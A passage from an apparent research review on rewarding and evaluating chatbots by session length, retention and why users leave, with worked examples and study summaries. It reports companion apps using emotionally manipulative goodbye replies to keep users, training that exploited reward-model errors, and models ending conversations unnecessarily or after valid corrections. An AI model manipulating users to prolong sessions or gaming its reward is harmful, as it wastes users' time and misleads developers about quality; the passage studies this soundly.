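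The reply most likely to keep the user for one more message may also not produce the longest session. Suppose 90% of users would answer reply X but only 20% of those would send another message after that, while 80% would answer reply Y and 80% of those would send another. The reward model prefers X with K = 1 but Y with K = 2, because 64% of users would send two more messages after Y and only 18% after X. This may be why Irvine and colleagues found that K = 2 worked better than K = 1. Raising K to 4 or 8 brought no further benefit.

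### Length within hours, retention after 30 days

The live tests assigned users at random to the chatbot with or without a reward model. With 12 million labelled replies, a reward model trained on the continuation label increased average conversation length by 51%. One trained on labels from the retry button, which users press to replace a reply they dislike, increased it by 21%. Ten times as many labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in length, while ten times as many parameters in the reward model added about 5.

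Session length also depended on things other than the text. Delaying every reply by one second reduced session length by 3%, and delaying it by two seconds reduced it by 6%. If the new system were slower, an evaluation by importance weighting would miss this loss.

Irvine and colleagues treat session length as a quick substitute for retention, which is what companies ultimately want. A length test took about 12 hours, but measuring 30-day retention takes a month, and each group has to keep the same system throughout. They ran one such test, giving each of three reward models to a separate group of new users. The table compares these groups with a fourth that had no reward model.

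| Reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Not retry the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Continue and not retry | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

All three reward models increased both length and retention, as the view predicts. But the no-retry label raised retention twice as much as the continuation label while adding very little length. A team that chose between these two after 12 hours would have picked the one that retained fewer users. The margin of error on each retention figure is about 4.5 points, so it is also unclear whether the combined label, which adds continuation, retained more users than the no-retry label alone.

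A likely reason is that a retry shows dissatisfaction in someone who has not left. Users who dislike a reply but care about the story may retry several times, and their sessions can be long. A turn count does not measure their annoyance, which could affect whether they open the app the next day.

### What developers have reported since 2025

Some developers still judge a social chatbot mainly by how long people stay. *PaRT* (2025) describes a chatbot that raises its own topics, based on the user's profile and current information from the web. In a seven-day live test, its conversations averaged 362 seconds, 22% longer than the 297-second average for chatbots that waited for the user to lead. *PaRT* uses duration as its main measure because it "directly reflects user engagement". Seconds are not quite equivalent to turns, since longer replies take longer to read.

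Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* project, which improved the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, used a continuation label much like Chai's. The label is 1 if the user replies within 10 minutes, so someone who replies after 15 minutes counts as having left, and the estimated hazard depends on that cutoff. The developers tried five user signals and kept two, continuation and the thumbs-up, which they used only to select training examples. They found such signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and relied mainly on trained annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were.

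Meta still measured success by how much people used the characters. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engages with the characters, and depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engage at all. Seven of eight new versions improved on their predecessors in week-long live tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Depth can mislead on its own, because a new version can change which users are in the average. Suppose 50 users send 10 messages each under the old version. Under the new one, they send 11 each, and 10 people who had sent none send 2 each. Nobody uses the product less, yet depth falls from 10 to 9.5 messages per user. Reporting breadth as well would show that more people are using the product.

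The one version that failed, V12, had looked the best offline. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, while the figure for successful versions was usually 50% to 65%. In the live test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

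A reward that ignores length can teach a model to end conversations too early. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports training a model to attract "love" reactions and testing each version live on at least a million prompts. These reactions increased, most of all in role-play, relationship support and companionship. However, the version with the strongest reward began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because warm goodbyes attract "love" reactions. A reward for continuing the conversation would have discouraged this.

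In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to Ash, a mental health support chatbot whose conversations are meant to improve users' health. They point out that people have to return to benefit, and that logs record every return, whereas many users never complete symptom questionnaires. Ash's heavier users also improve more on a standard depression questionnaire, although this may be because people who feel better are more willing to continue.

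Zhu and colleagues trained a model to predict 39 signals after each reply, including whether the user would abandon the session and whether they would return within several days. They used its predictions to choose among candidate replies in conversations with simulated users. A separate model estimated retention. In earlier live experiments, the retention model had correctly predicted the direction of change in 86% of comparisons where both the simulation and the live test showed a clear difference.

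Choosing replies only by how likely the user was predicted to return raised estimated retention by 0.8 percentage points, less than half the gain from a weighted combination of 26 signals. A single reply has little influence on whether someone comes back days later, so the predictions for candidate replies were nearly identical. Rewarding long messages from users lowered estimated retention by 1.1 points and led users to express more distress. The weighted combination included user returns along with signs of insight and commitment to change, and a chatbot trained on it significantly improved retention among real users.

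## The case against rewarding session length

Users often end a conversation because they got the help they needed. Someone who asks why a spreadsheet formula returns an error, and gets the right fix in the first reply, may have no reason to write again. If the same fix comes only in the fourth reply, a reward proportional to session length is four times as high.

In the example with 200 users, adding a bonus of c per turn to the score puts system B ahead of system A once c exceeds 0.6, although A solves more problems. B's sessions are longer because B is slower to solve problems. Sixty of its users take a second turn, compared with 40 of A's, mainly because A solves 40 more problems at turn 1. If those 40 users had needed a second turn, 80 of A's users would have taken one, and A would have had the longer sessions.

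Suppose A's developers then improve it so that it solves in one turn the 20 problems that used to take two. A still solves 70 problems, but its average length falls from 1.4 turns to 1.2, so B now overtakes it when c is only 0.3.

The mistake is in the reward, so better estimation would not fix it. An evaluator who knew each system's expected session length exactly would still rank B first if the bonus were large enough.

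### Worse search results, more searches

Search engines had this problem years before chatbots did. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe a Bing experiment in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more ads because the ads were now more relevant compared with the results.

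Both changes looked like good news because Microsoft's executives judged Bing partly by its share of all searches and its revenue per search. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if the goal were short-term gains in these numbers, Bing would degrade its results on purpose.

The bug is good evidence because it occurred in an A/B test, so the poor results must have caused the extra queries. Comparing heavy and light searchers would not have shown this, because the heavy searchers might have had more to look up.

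To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session here ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of an experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so that number cannot show which version is better. The number of queries per session is ambiguous, since a rise may mean that people are struggling and a fall may mean that they have given up. Kohavi and colleagues want queries per session to be as low as possible, provided users complete their tasks. They prefer to raise sessions per user, because they expect satisfied people to come back more often.

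Suppose the average user makes 10 visits a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries in total. After a bad update, the same user makes 9 visits with 2.5 queries each, or 22.5 in total. Total queries have risen by 12.5%, while visits have fallen by 10%.

The same distinction applies to the Agnes AI experiment. Kohavi and colleagues would count the warm persona's extra sessions in its favor, but the extra rounds per session could mean that people enjoyed the conversations or took longer to get what they wanted.

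### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Bing's extra queries were an accident, but companion apps have a financial reason to keep people talking, since most sell subscriptions, extra features or advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas and two colleagues, examines how these apps respond when a user says goodbye.

In one study, researchers began by auditing six chatbot apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation to keep the user there. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. The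 most common tactics were suggesting that the user was leaving too soon and implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot.

The audit does not show that rewarding length produced these replies. The contrast with Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, is suggestive, but Flourish is one app and differs from the others in many ways. Chai has trained reward models to predict whether users will write back, yet it had the lowest rate of the other five. On Character.ai, users create many of the characters and may have made some of them clingy on purpose.

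The experiments give firmer evidence. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then sent a goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could stop or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies (the neutral one was worded differently) and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

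| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

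Because chance decided which reply people got, the replies caused the differences in the two middle columns. All five manipulative replies prolonged the conversation.

The extra turns were often attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to go. Many were being polite, and some were annoyed. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. Judging by the questionnaires, people stayed after the hint out of curiosity, and anger was one reason they sent more messages after all five replies.

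In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint had about the same effect after 5 minutes of chat as after 15. Participants also rated how much they had expected to enjoy continuing, and the average was about 57 out of 100 whether they had received the hint or a neutral farewell. So the one-sentence hint made conversations longer without making people expect to enjoy them more.

Such a sentence could raise a company's average session length. If users say goodbye in about 12% of conversations, as in two of the study's datasets, and the hint adds 3.4 messages to each of those, the average over all conversations rises by 0.4 messages. For a service whose users send five messages per session, that is an 8% increase. If length were the goal, the hint would count as a success in an A/B test, and also in a good off-policy estimate from a log that contained both kinds of reply.

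These effects may be smaller in ordinary use. The participants were in a paid study and said goodbye when the software told them to, so they may have been easier to keep in the conversation than someone with a real reason to leave. Stated intentions to quit are also weaker evidence than the extra messages, because they come from people who imagined using a fictional app. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that users punish manipulation. The hint prolonged conversations the most, and readers were no more inclined to quit after it than after a neutral reply, even though they rated it as more manipulative.

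### Satisfaction in long and short conversations

Most other evidence compares the ratings of long and short conversations that people happened to have. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) analyzed about 2,100 conversations with an AI assistant. Participants had rated their own conversations on a five-point scale. After adjusting for differences between users, the study found that each additional turn was associated with a rating 0.076 points lower, or about 0.4 points for five turns.

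| Use | Conversations | Change in rating per extra turn |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | 142 | −0.12 |
| Troubleshooting | 411 | −0.11 |
| Casual interaction | 326 | −0.09 |
| Learning | 646 | −0.09 |
| Accessibility support | 417 | −0.07 |
| Creative work | 176 | no significant linear effect |

The result for casual interaction is the strongest evidence against the view that longer is better, since small talk is where that view should hold. However, the participants were in a data collection project and talking to a general assistant, so people who choose a companion app for fun may behave differently. A straight line is also only a rough summary, because the researchers found significant curves in the relationship between length and satisfaction.

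In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 378 multi-turn programming conversations from two public collections and found that satisfaction also fell as conversations grew longer. An increase in bug fixing may explain the decline. Bug fixing made up between 11.5% and 15.1% of the main tasks in conversations of two to four turns and over 25% at five and six turns. It peaked at 71.4% at 14 turns, although the sample probably contains few conversations of that length. The researchers conclude that long conversations typically begin with code that doesn't meet the user's needs, and then turn into a cycle of corrections.

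The satisfaction scores in this study came from a language model, not from users, with manual checks on part of the data. The researchers found in a separate test that language models tend to overestimate satisfaction. The sample also excludes single-turn conversations, which made up 71% of the programming conversations they extracted. Some of those users got working code at once and others gave up, so the study cannot show whether the shortest conversations were the best.

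Ratings of social chatbots are less consistently related to conversation length. In *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, Paranjape, See and colleagues (2020) report that ratings of their bot, built for a later round of the Alexa Prize, rose with the number of turns and eventually fell. One explanation they offer is that the novelty wore off because the bot had limited content. They also cite a 2018 analysis of conversations with all the competing bots, in which longer conversations had higher ratings. In the live test by Serban and colleagues, also part of the Alexa Prize, the shortest and longest conversations received the highest scores.

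An evaluator can't use any of these curves to predict what would happen if a new system made sessions longer. Hard problems take more turns and leave more people dissatisfied, which is enough to produce a negative correlation between session length and satisfaction even if every extra turn helps.

Suppose half of all users have an easy problem, which a system solves in one turn, and they give it a rating of 5. The other half have a hard problem, which the system fails to solve before ending the session after four turns, and they give it a rating of 2. A new version handles easy problems in the same way but spends six turns on hard ones, solves most of them and gets a rating of 4. The average length rises from 2.5 turns to 3.5, and the average rating rises from 3.5 to 4.5. Yet under both versions, long sessions have lower ratings than short ones. An evaluator who used that correlation to penalize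 length might reject the better version.

This caution also applies to positive correlations, including those that supporters of length rely on. Randomly assigning systems or replies avoids the problem. The Bing experiment and the goodbye experiments both did this. They show that a system can cause extra activity that doesn't benefit users, but not how often this happens, because the Bing experiment involved an obvious fault and the goodbye experiments tested replies designed to keep people from leaving.

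### Counting the turns before a full answer

A raw turn count does not distinguish the turns a problem needs from those a system adds. *Asking Forever* (Coalson, Fang and Hong, 2026) proposes a way to measure the difference. It uses the term "turn amplification" for conversations that continue after the system should have fully answered the user's original question.

Their procedure gives a model a question from a standard test. After each reply, a second language model judges whether the question now has a complete answer. The conversation ends if the answer is complete or the conversation has reached a maximum length. Otherwise, the judge writes the user's next message. The measure is the average number of replies per conversation.

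Four ordinary language models needed an average of 1.0 to 1.1 replies for general requests and for mathematics problems. Logs of real conversations lack this baseline. If other models can answer the same questions in one turn, a system that takes four turns is probably adding delay.

The measure covers less than its definition suggests. Counting stops at the first complete answer, so it misses later turns, such as those in the goodbye experiments. The judge checks whether an answer is complete, not whether it is correct, so a system that gives a confident wrong answer gets the best possible score. The simulated users keep replying until the conversation reaches its limit, even when real users might have left. Test questions also usually contain all the information a model needs, whereas someone who writes "find me a hotel" has left out the city and the dates, so a helpful system would need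 to ask a clarifying question.

An evaluator could apply the same idea to recorded sessions by having a judge mark the first complete answer in each one, then counting the turns up to that answer separately from the turns after it. The number of turns up to the answer would measure how quickly a system helps, if the judge also checked correctness and the evaluator compared similar questions. The number of turns after it would still be ambiguous. A user who gets a complete recipe at turn 2 and then asks three questions about wine has started a new topic, and those turns may be as useful as the first two.

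### What developers say about time spent

Some developers have publicly rejected time spent as a goal. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company cares more about whether people do what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". The company also introduced break reminders during long sessions.

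In the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. So the company treats engagement as a sign of quality, but it looks at return visits, as Kohavi and colleagues recommended for Bing.

In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* repeated the commitment more plainly: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI was planning to test ads below ChatGPT's answers for American adults on the free and cheapest paid tiers. This would give the company a new reason to want longer conversations, since they create more places to show ads.

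Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026), a news report from July, describes an Anthropic feature that uses Claude to help people decide when not to use Claude. The company presents it as a way to think about how often to use AI and which tasks are better left to a human.

These statements of intent do not show which signals a company uses to train its models or choose which version to launch. A developer can also lengthen sessions without meaning to. Instructions to be warm and engaging were enough to lengthen sessions in the Agnes AI experiment, so training a model to be friendlier may also lengthen them, even if the team never rewards length. The team would have to compare session lengths under the old and new versions, and then check whether users got more out of the longer sessions.

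### Return visits, outcomes and conversations without a task

Supporters of engagement measures can accept much of this criticism and still argue for counting return visits. Someone who found yesterday's conversation a waste of time is less likely to open the app today. In Chai's month-long test, the reward model that increased session length the most did not retain the most users, which supports distinguishing return visits from session length.

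Counting return visits can also reward failure. In the example with 200 users, suppose everyone whose problem remains unsolved comes back once the next day. System A then has 130 sessions from its 100 users and system B has 142, so B scores higher on sessions per user as well. Kohavi and colleagues recognized this general problem and would count tasks per user instead if they had a good way to identify tasks. A and B would then be equal, with one task per user, and the evaluator would still need to know how many tasks each system completed.

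Retention may also fail to detect manipulation. If the readers in the goodbye study predicted their own behavior correctly, an app that hints that it has one more thing to say would prolong conversations without losing any users. Its retention would not fall, even though it had taken up time that its users meant to spend elsewhere.

Another reply is to combine length with a measured outcome, for example by giving the bonus of c per turn only in sessions that solve the problem. A's solved sessions contain 90 turns and B's contain 106, so B needs a bonus above 0.75 to overtake A, compared with 0.6 when every turn counts. The improvement is modest because the bonus still rewards B for taking longer to solve problems.

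Length is safer to use as evidence about the outcome than as a reward. Gooding and Grefenstette used it this way, training a model to predict the user's rating from the number of turns, the pauses, the amount of repetition and similar features. A long conversation could score high or low, depending on the other features. Given two conversations with different ratings, the model picked the higher-rated one 68% of the time, compared with 70% for a language model that read the transcripts and 80% for a combination of the two.

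Such a model learns from correlations in existing conversations. These correlations may not hold for a new system, especially one trained to score well on those features. Gooding and Grefenstette tested how well the model predicted ratings, but not what would happen if a developer used it as a reward.

The strongest defense of length remains that some conversations, such as role-play or practicing French, have no task to finish. Long conversations can be productive at work as well. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index*, a study of 9,830 conversations with Claude, found that skilled use of AI was strongly associated with longer conversations in which people refine the AI's responses. This is a correlation too, and skilled users may simply bring bigger projects. But the result fits the finding that creative work was the only common use where ratings did not fall steadily with length.

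Even in a conversation without a task, the user may not want every turn. The goodbye experiments used a companion chatbot, the kind of system for which supporters consider length most appropriate. Most of the people who stayed after a manipulative reply were still trying to leave. An evaluator who wants to reward length in social chat could stop counting at the user's first goodbye, so that delaying the departure would not raise the score. This would remove the reward for the tactics in that study, but only in the minority of sessions where people say goodbye. It would not affect a chatbot that keeps people from saying goodbye by ending each message with a cliffhanger.

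## Whether a log can show why a session ended

Several of the methods above need to know which users left satisfied. Logs rarely record this, so evaluators have to infer it.

### Competing risks

Survival analysis treats different kinds of ending as competing risks and gives each one its own hazard. For a session that has reached turn t, let c(t) be the probability that it ends there in completion, a(t) in abandonment, d(t) by the system's decision and k(t) because the recording stops. A session can end only once, so the hazards add up:

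h(t) = c(t) + a(t) + d(t) + k(t)

Multiplying the values of 1 − h(t) up to turn t gives S(t), the survival function of the recorded sessions. The probability that a session ends in completion at turn t is S(t − 1) × c(t), and summing this over all turns gives the share of sessions that end in completion. For system A this share is 0.7, which matches the value calculated earlier.

Two systems can have the same sum h(t) even if the terms that make it up are very different. In this example, systems E and F have 100 sessions each.

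| | Sessions ending | E: completed | E: abandoned | F: completed | F: abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Turn 2 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Turn 3 | 30 | 24 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 79 | 21 | 21 | 79 |

Systems E and F both average 1.8 turns, but E helps 79 users and F helps 21. A Kaplan–Meier curve, or any other estimate based only on length, would be identical for the two. A larger log would make the estimate more precise but would not distinguish E from F.

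Even when a log records causes, the share of sessions that end in abandonment can mislead. Suppose 10% of the remaining users give up at each turn with either of two systems. If the first system also solves the problems of 50% of them at each turn and the second solves only 10%, a sixth of the first system's sessions end in abandonment (0.1 / 0.6), compared with half of the second's (0.1 / 0.2). The second system's users are no more likely to give up at any given turn, but their sessions last longer on average, so they have more chances to give up.

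### Silence under different rules

Companies that charge for each solved problem have to decide whether to charge when a customer leaves without saying if the answer helped. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* explains the rules for Fin, a customer-service bot from the software company Intercom, which charges $0.99 per resolution. Intercom counts a confirmed resolution if the customer says the answer helped, and an assumed resolution, at the same price, if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. Assumed resolutions include frustrated customers who leave silently, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. If Fin's last message was a clarifying question and the customer doesn't reply, Intercom counts the conversation as abandoned and doesn't charge for it.

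*TRACE* (2026), a method for finding out why conversations with AI agents go wrong, uses nearly the opposite rule. It treats an abrupt exit as strong evidence of dissatisfaction and gives it the same weight as a thumbs-down.

In the example with 200 users, suppose every reply is an answer and every user leaves abruptly without comment. Intercom's rule would give each system 100 resolutions out of 100, and a rule that counts every abrupt exit as a failure would give each system none.

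Intercom's rule can also favor a bot that guesses over one that asks. If 30 of 100 customers would leave after the first reply whatever it contained, a bot that guesses is credited with 30 resolutions, while a bot that asks which product they mean is left with 30 abandoned conversations. The style of a reply does seem to affect how people continue, though. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), users of an AI that asked for context often answered its questions, while users of a baseline AI were more likely to change the subject or end the conversation earlier. The baseline users may have had enough information, or the answers may not have addressed what they wanted to know.

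Zendesk, which also sells customer-service bots, counts a conversation as resolved only after 72 hours of inactivity and an AI check that the bot's response was relevant. This is stricter, but a relevant response can still fail to solve the user's problem. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* introduces separate categories for "contained" and "verified" resolutions.

### What users write before they leave

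Users who comment on an answer are easier to classify. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) describes a small model that takes the bot's last message and the customer's reply and classifies the reply as containing positive feedback, negative feedback or none. Intercom trained it on about 900,000 interactions labelled by a larger language model, and the two models' labels matched on 96.5% of test cases.

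Agreement with a third model, Claude 4 Sonnet, was lower. In a sample of 5,000 cases, Claude's labels differed from nearly a quarter of each model's negative labels, and each model missed a similar share of the replies that Claude labeled negative. When one customer replied "Ok" to an offer of further help, the larger model counted it as positive feedback. None of these comparisons used the customers' own opinions as the standard.

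Other researchers infer satisfaction from the user's next message, as *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) does for programmers. It counts thanks or a smooth move to the next step as satisfaction, and a new error caused by the AI's suggestion as dissatisfaction. A third label, "cannot judge", covers cases such as a new error message without comment. When Zhang and colleagues checked a language model's satisfaction scores by hand, they also looked for thanks and complaints in the next message, and they agreed with the model in over 87% of cases. As with missing ratings, this evidence does not exist for the last reply in a session.

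*Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) shows that a log may contain little evidence of what users did after receiving advice. It examined 67 episodes in which people got advice about buying something. In 49 of them, the user wrote nothing relevant afterward. In the other 18, nobody reported a purchase or said that they had given up on the idea. One user rejected the suggested accommodation because of its cost and distance, but may have booked something else. All 67 outcomes are therefore unknown, so the results do not imply a purchase rate of zero. Relevant follow-up messages were more common in English episodes (35%) than in other languages (15%), so a method that relies on them may represent some groups of users better than others.

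Goodbyes give some evidence of why a session ended, but mostly for long sessions. In the conversations that *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* examined, users were more likely to say goodbye after exchanging more messages, and the rate exceeded 50% among the most engaged users. An evaluator who studied only sessions with a goodbye would learn little about people who leave after one reply.

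### Predicting departures from a bank's chatbot

In *Tell Me When Users Leave*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2021) tried to detect abandonment in three months of logs from a bank's chatbot, covering 1,837 users. Two people labeled the exchanges for details such as whether the user had typed or pressed a button, and whether the bot had understood. Their models then used four consecutive exchanges to predict whether the user would leave after the last one.

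The best model had an AUROC of 95.7%, which means that a randomly chosen departure scored higher than a randomly chosen non-departure 95.7% of the time. Typed requests that the bot could not understand were among the strongest signs that a user would leave. When the researchers hid the last exchange, performance dropped sharply for every model except one that read the raw text instead of the hand labels. They suspect that people often leave in immediate response to an error message.

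These results show that departures can be predictable, but the models may not distinguish abandonment from completion. The study defined abandonment as staying away for more than 10 days, which could also describe someone who checked an exchange rate before a trip and had no further questions. It sorted departures into five groups by their most important signs, and in four of the groups these signs included the bot having accomplished the task, so the definition probably covers many satisfied users.

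The accuracy may also be lower in live use, because one of the hand labels marked the last message on a topic, which the labelers could identify only by reading what came next. The study also left out sessions with fewer than four exchanges, so it provides no evidence about the shortest ones.

A longer history of each user can help predict who will stop using an assistant, but it does not show whether the assistant's responses were the reason. *Prediction of Prospective User Engagement with Intelligent Assistants* (Sano, Kaji and Sassano, 2016) used eight weeks of logs from a Japanese voice assistant to predict who would not use it at all in the following eight weeks. Its model identified 71% of the people who stopped, and 55% of the people it flagged did stop. The best predictors were how often and how recently people had used the assistant. A version of the model given only the kinds of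 response people had received did about as well as one given only their number of sessions.

### Good abandonment in web search

Search engines long treated a search without a click as a failure. *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva et al., 2016) describes an exception called good abandonment, in which the user is satisfied without clicking. For example, someone who searches for tomorrow's weather and sees the forecast at the top of the page has no reason to click.

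Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, call telling good abandonment from bad a hard problem and note that earlier studies worked offline with manually labeled data. Chuklin and Serdyukov, in *Good Abandonments in Factoid Queries*, point out that a results page may look sufficient to an assessor even if it didn't satisfy the person who searched. Similarly, a language model reading a transcript may conclude that a chatbot solved someone's problem when it didn't.

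*Leaving So Soon?* asked searchers for their reasons as they left. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five abandonments were unrelated to satisfaction. Models trained on these answers accurately predicted the reasons from the query, the results and behavior such as scrolling and cursor movements. A similar approach might work for chatbots, but the developer would have to collect users' stated reasons and record their on-screen behavior, since a transcript contains neither.

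*No Interaction as Indicator of Search Satisfaction* explains that the problem remains in randomized experiments. An A/B test can show that a new results page makes more people leave without clicking, but not whether they left because the page answered their question or because it was defective.

### Errors that differ between systems

A classifier that makes mistakes can still be useful if the evaluator knows how often it makes them. In the example with 200 users, suppose a classifier judges who left satisfied after turn 1, and the evaluator already knows the outcomes at turn 2. The classifier is right about 80% of the satisfied users and 80% of the others. It labels 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 of A's users as satisfied, and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 of B's. The evaluator can recover the true numbers with

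satisfied users = (number labeled satisfied − 0.2 × number who left) / 0.6

This gives (42 − 12) / 0.6 = 50 for A and (14 − 8) / 0.6 = 10 for B.

The correction fails if the classifier makes more mistakes with one system than with the other. For example, if B's wrong answers sound confident, the classifier might label as satisfied half of the 30 users B failed. It would then label 8 + 15 = 23 of B's users as satisfied, and the same formula would give 25 instead of 10. B's total would rise from 58 to 73, above A's 70. Evaluators should therefore check the classifier separately on each system, but they cannot do this for a system that has never had users.

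### Sessions that the system ends

A log can easily record that the system ended a session. It is harder to evaluate a system that can end sessions when the logs come from one that cannot.

*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) studied how often language models leave conversations when they have the option. It tested three ways of leaving: a tool that closes the conversation, a phrase the model can write, and an inserted message asking the model whether it wants to continue. Three models responded to every user message in recorded conversations from two public collections. The models left 0.28% to 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method.

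Ensign and colleagues think these figures are too high. Models sometimes left more often when another model had written the earlier replies, which could inflate the rates up to fourfold. The inserted message also produced false exits at a rate of 22%. After adjusting for both problems, they estimate that models would leave between 0.06% and 7% of real conversations.

The model ended many sessions after abuse or harmful requests, but it ended some after a request for role-play or after a user correctly pointed out its mistake. An evaluator should therefore not treat all system-ended sessions alike, because the developer may have intended the system to end conversations with abusive users, whereas ending one after a valid correction leaves a user without help they still need.

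Some dialogue systems can end a conversation themselves. Ensign and colleagues report that Bing's chat mode could do this, and that users complained it did so too often. Auren, a paid personal-growth app that runs on Claude, can block a user temporarily or permanently. Anthropic lets Claude end a conversation only if several attempts to redirect it have failed or the user asks, and tells Claude not to do so when someone may be at imminent risk of harm. After Claude ends a conversation, the user can immediately start a new chat or continue from an edited earlier message, so the logging rules must specify whether the edited conversation counts as a new session.

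Suppose a developer wants to let a system end sessions, which it currently never does. The new version would behave identically except when a user becomes abusive, which happens once in 10% of sessions. It would then end the session with probability 0.3. The log contains no sessions that the system ended, and the importance weight for such a session would require dividing 0.3 by zero. Statisticians would say that the target policy has no support in the log for this action.

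All the abusive sessions in the log continued. The new version would continue each one with probability 0.7, so each has a weight of 0.7. The average weight is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97, which is 0.03 below 1 because the new version would end 3% of sessions. If each session's reward is between 0 and 1, ordinary importance sampling could underestimate the value by up to 0.03. Weighted importance sampling would divide by 0.97, which is correct only if the ended sessions are worth as much as the average of the rest. More data from the old system would not fix either problem.

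The evaluator could assign a reward of zero to every session that the system ends, but the log would still contain no information about whether users would calm down, start a new chat or stop using the product. A live system that ended a random 5% of eligible conversations would provide that information. The ratio for an ending would then be 0.3 / 0.05 = 6, which is large but usable.

The option to leave might also affect the model's replies before it uses the option. kuber.studio's *AI Can Hang Up Now It Still Takes the Abuse* describes an experiment to test this by comparing the same model with and without the option. If earlier replies do change, their ratios will also differ from 1.

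### A health coach with seven users

The health-coaching study by Ozolcer and Bae is one of the few to apply off-policy evaluation to a language model's conversations with real users. It shows how far current practice is from estimating the effects of users leaving. The study was a pilot with seven students. Their 23 sessions contained 350 turns, 70 of which had no rating. Two measures of conversation length in the log agreed only 82.6% of the time.

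Ratings were not missing completely at random, since a model could partly predict which turns would have one (AUROC 0.71). Ozolcer and Bae corrected for this by giving more weight to ratings from turns that were unlikely to receive one. The weighting does not account for turns that never took place.

Researchers compared four rules for when a health-coaching system should use a tool, such as a web search or a program that analyzes the user's health data. Always using a tool had the highest combined score, 0.304, although its 95% interval ran from 0.001 to 0.524. Never using one scored 0.044. Always using a tool also had the lowest score on objective measures, which was possible because the combined score used different weights and estimation methods. For users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard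 deviations compared with never using one.

Such a rule might also make those users leave sooner, which the study's per-turn estimates don't account for. Average ratings fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 from turn 15 onward. The coach may have become less helpful, or the longer sessions may have involved different users and harder questions. Ozolcer and Bae list the small sample and the estimated logging probabilities among the study's limitations.

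### How much the ranking depends on unknown outcomes

When evaluators don't know why users left, they can calculate how the result changes under different assumptions. In the example with 200 users, suppose an evaluator knows the outcomes at turn 2, but only the number of users who left after turn 1, which was 60 for A and 40 for B. If the same share p of each group left satisfied, A scores 20 + 60p and B scores 48 + 40p, so B leads for every p from 0 to 1. A actually leads 70 to 58 because 83% of the users who left A after turn 1 had a solution, compared with 25% of those who left B.

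Even an evaluator who knows why every session ended does not know whether the users who left with their problems unsolved would have succeeded if they had stayed. There are 10 of these users for A and 30 for B. If the same share q of them would have succeeded with each system, A scores 70 + 10q and B scores 58 + 30q.

| q | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 58 |
| 0.3 | 73 | 67 |
| 0.6 | 76 | 76 |
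| 0.8 | 78 | 82 |
| 1 | 80 | 88 |

If q, the share of unsolved leavers who would have succeeded, is the same for both systems, B is ahead when q is above 0.6. If q differs, B is ahead when its q is greater than 0.4 plus a third of A's. That threshold is 0.4 if none of A's unsolved leavers would have succeeded, and about 0.73 if all of them would have. The earlier missing-data estimate was based on assumed values of 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, which put B ahead by 82 to 75.

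Whatever q is, A would still solve more problems in live use, where users are free to leave.

### Measuring why users leave and what they would have gained

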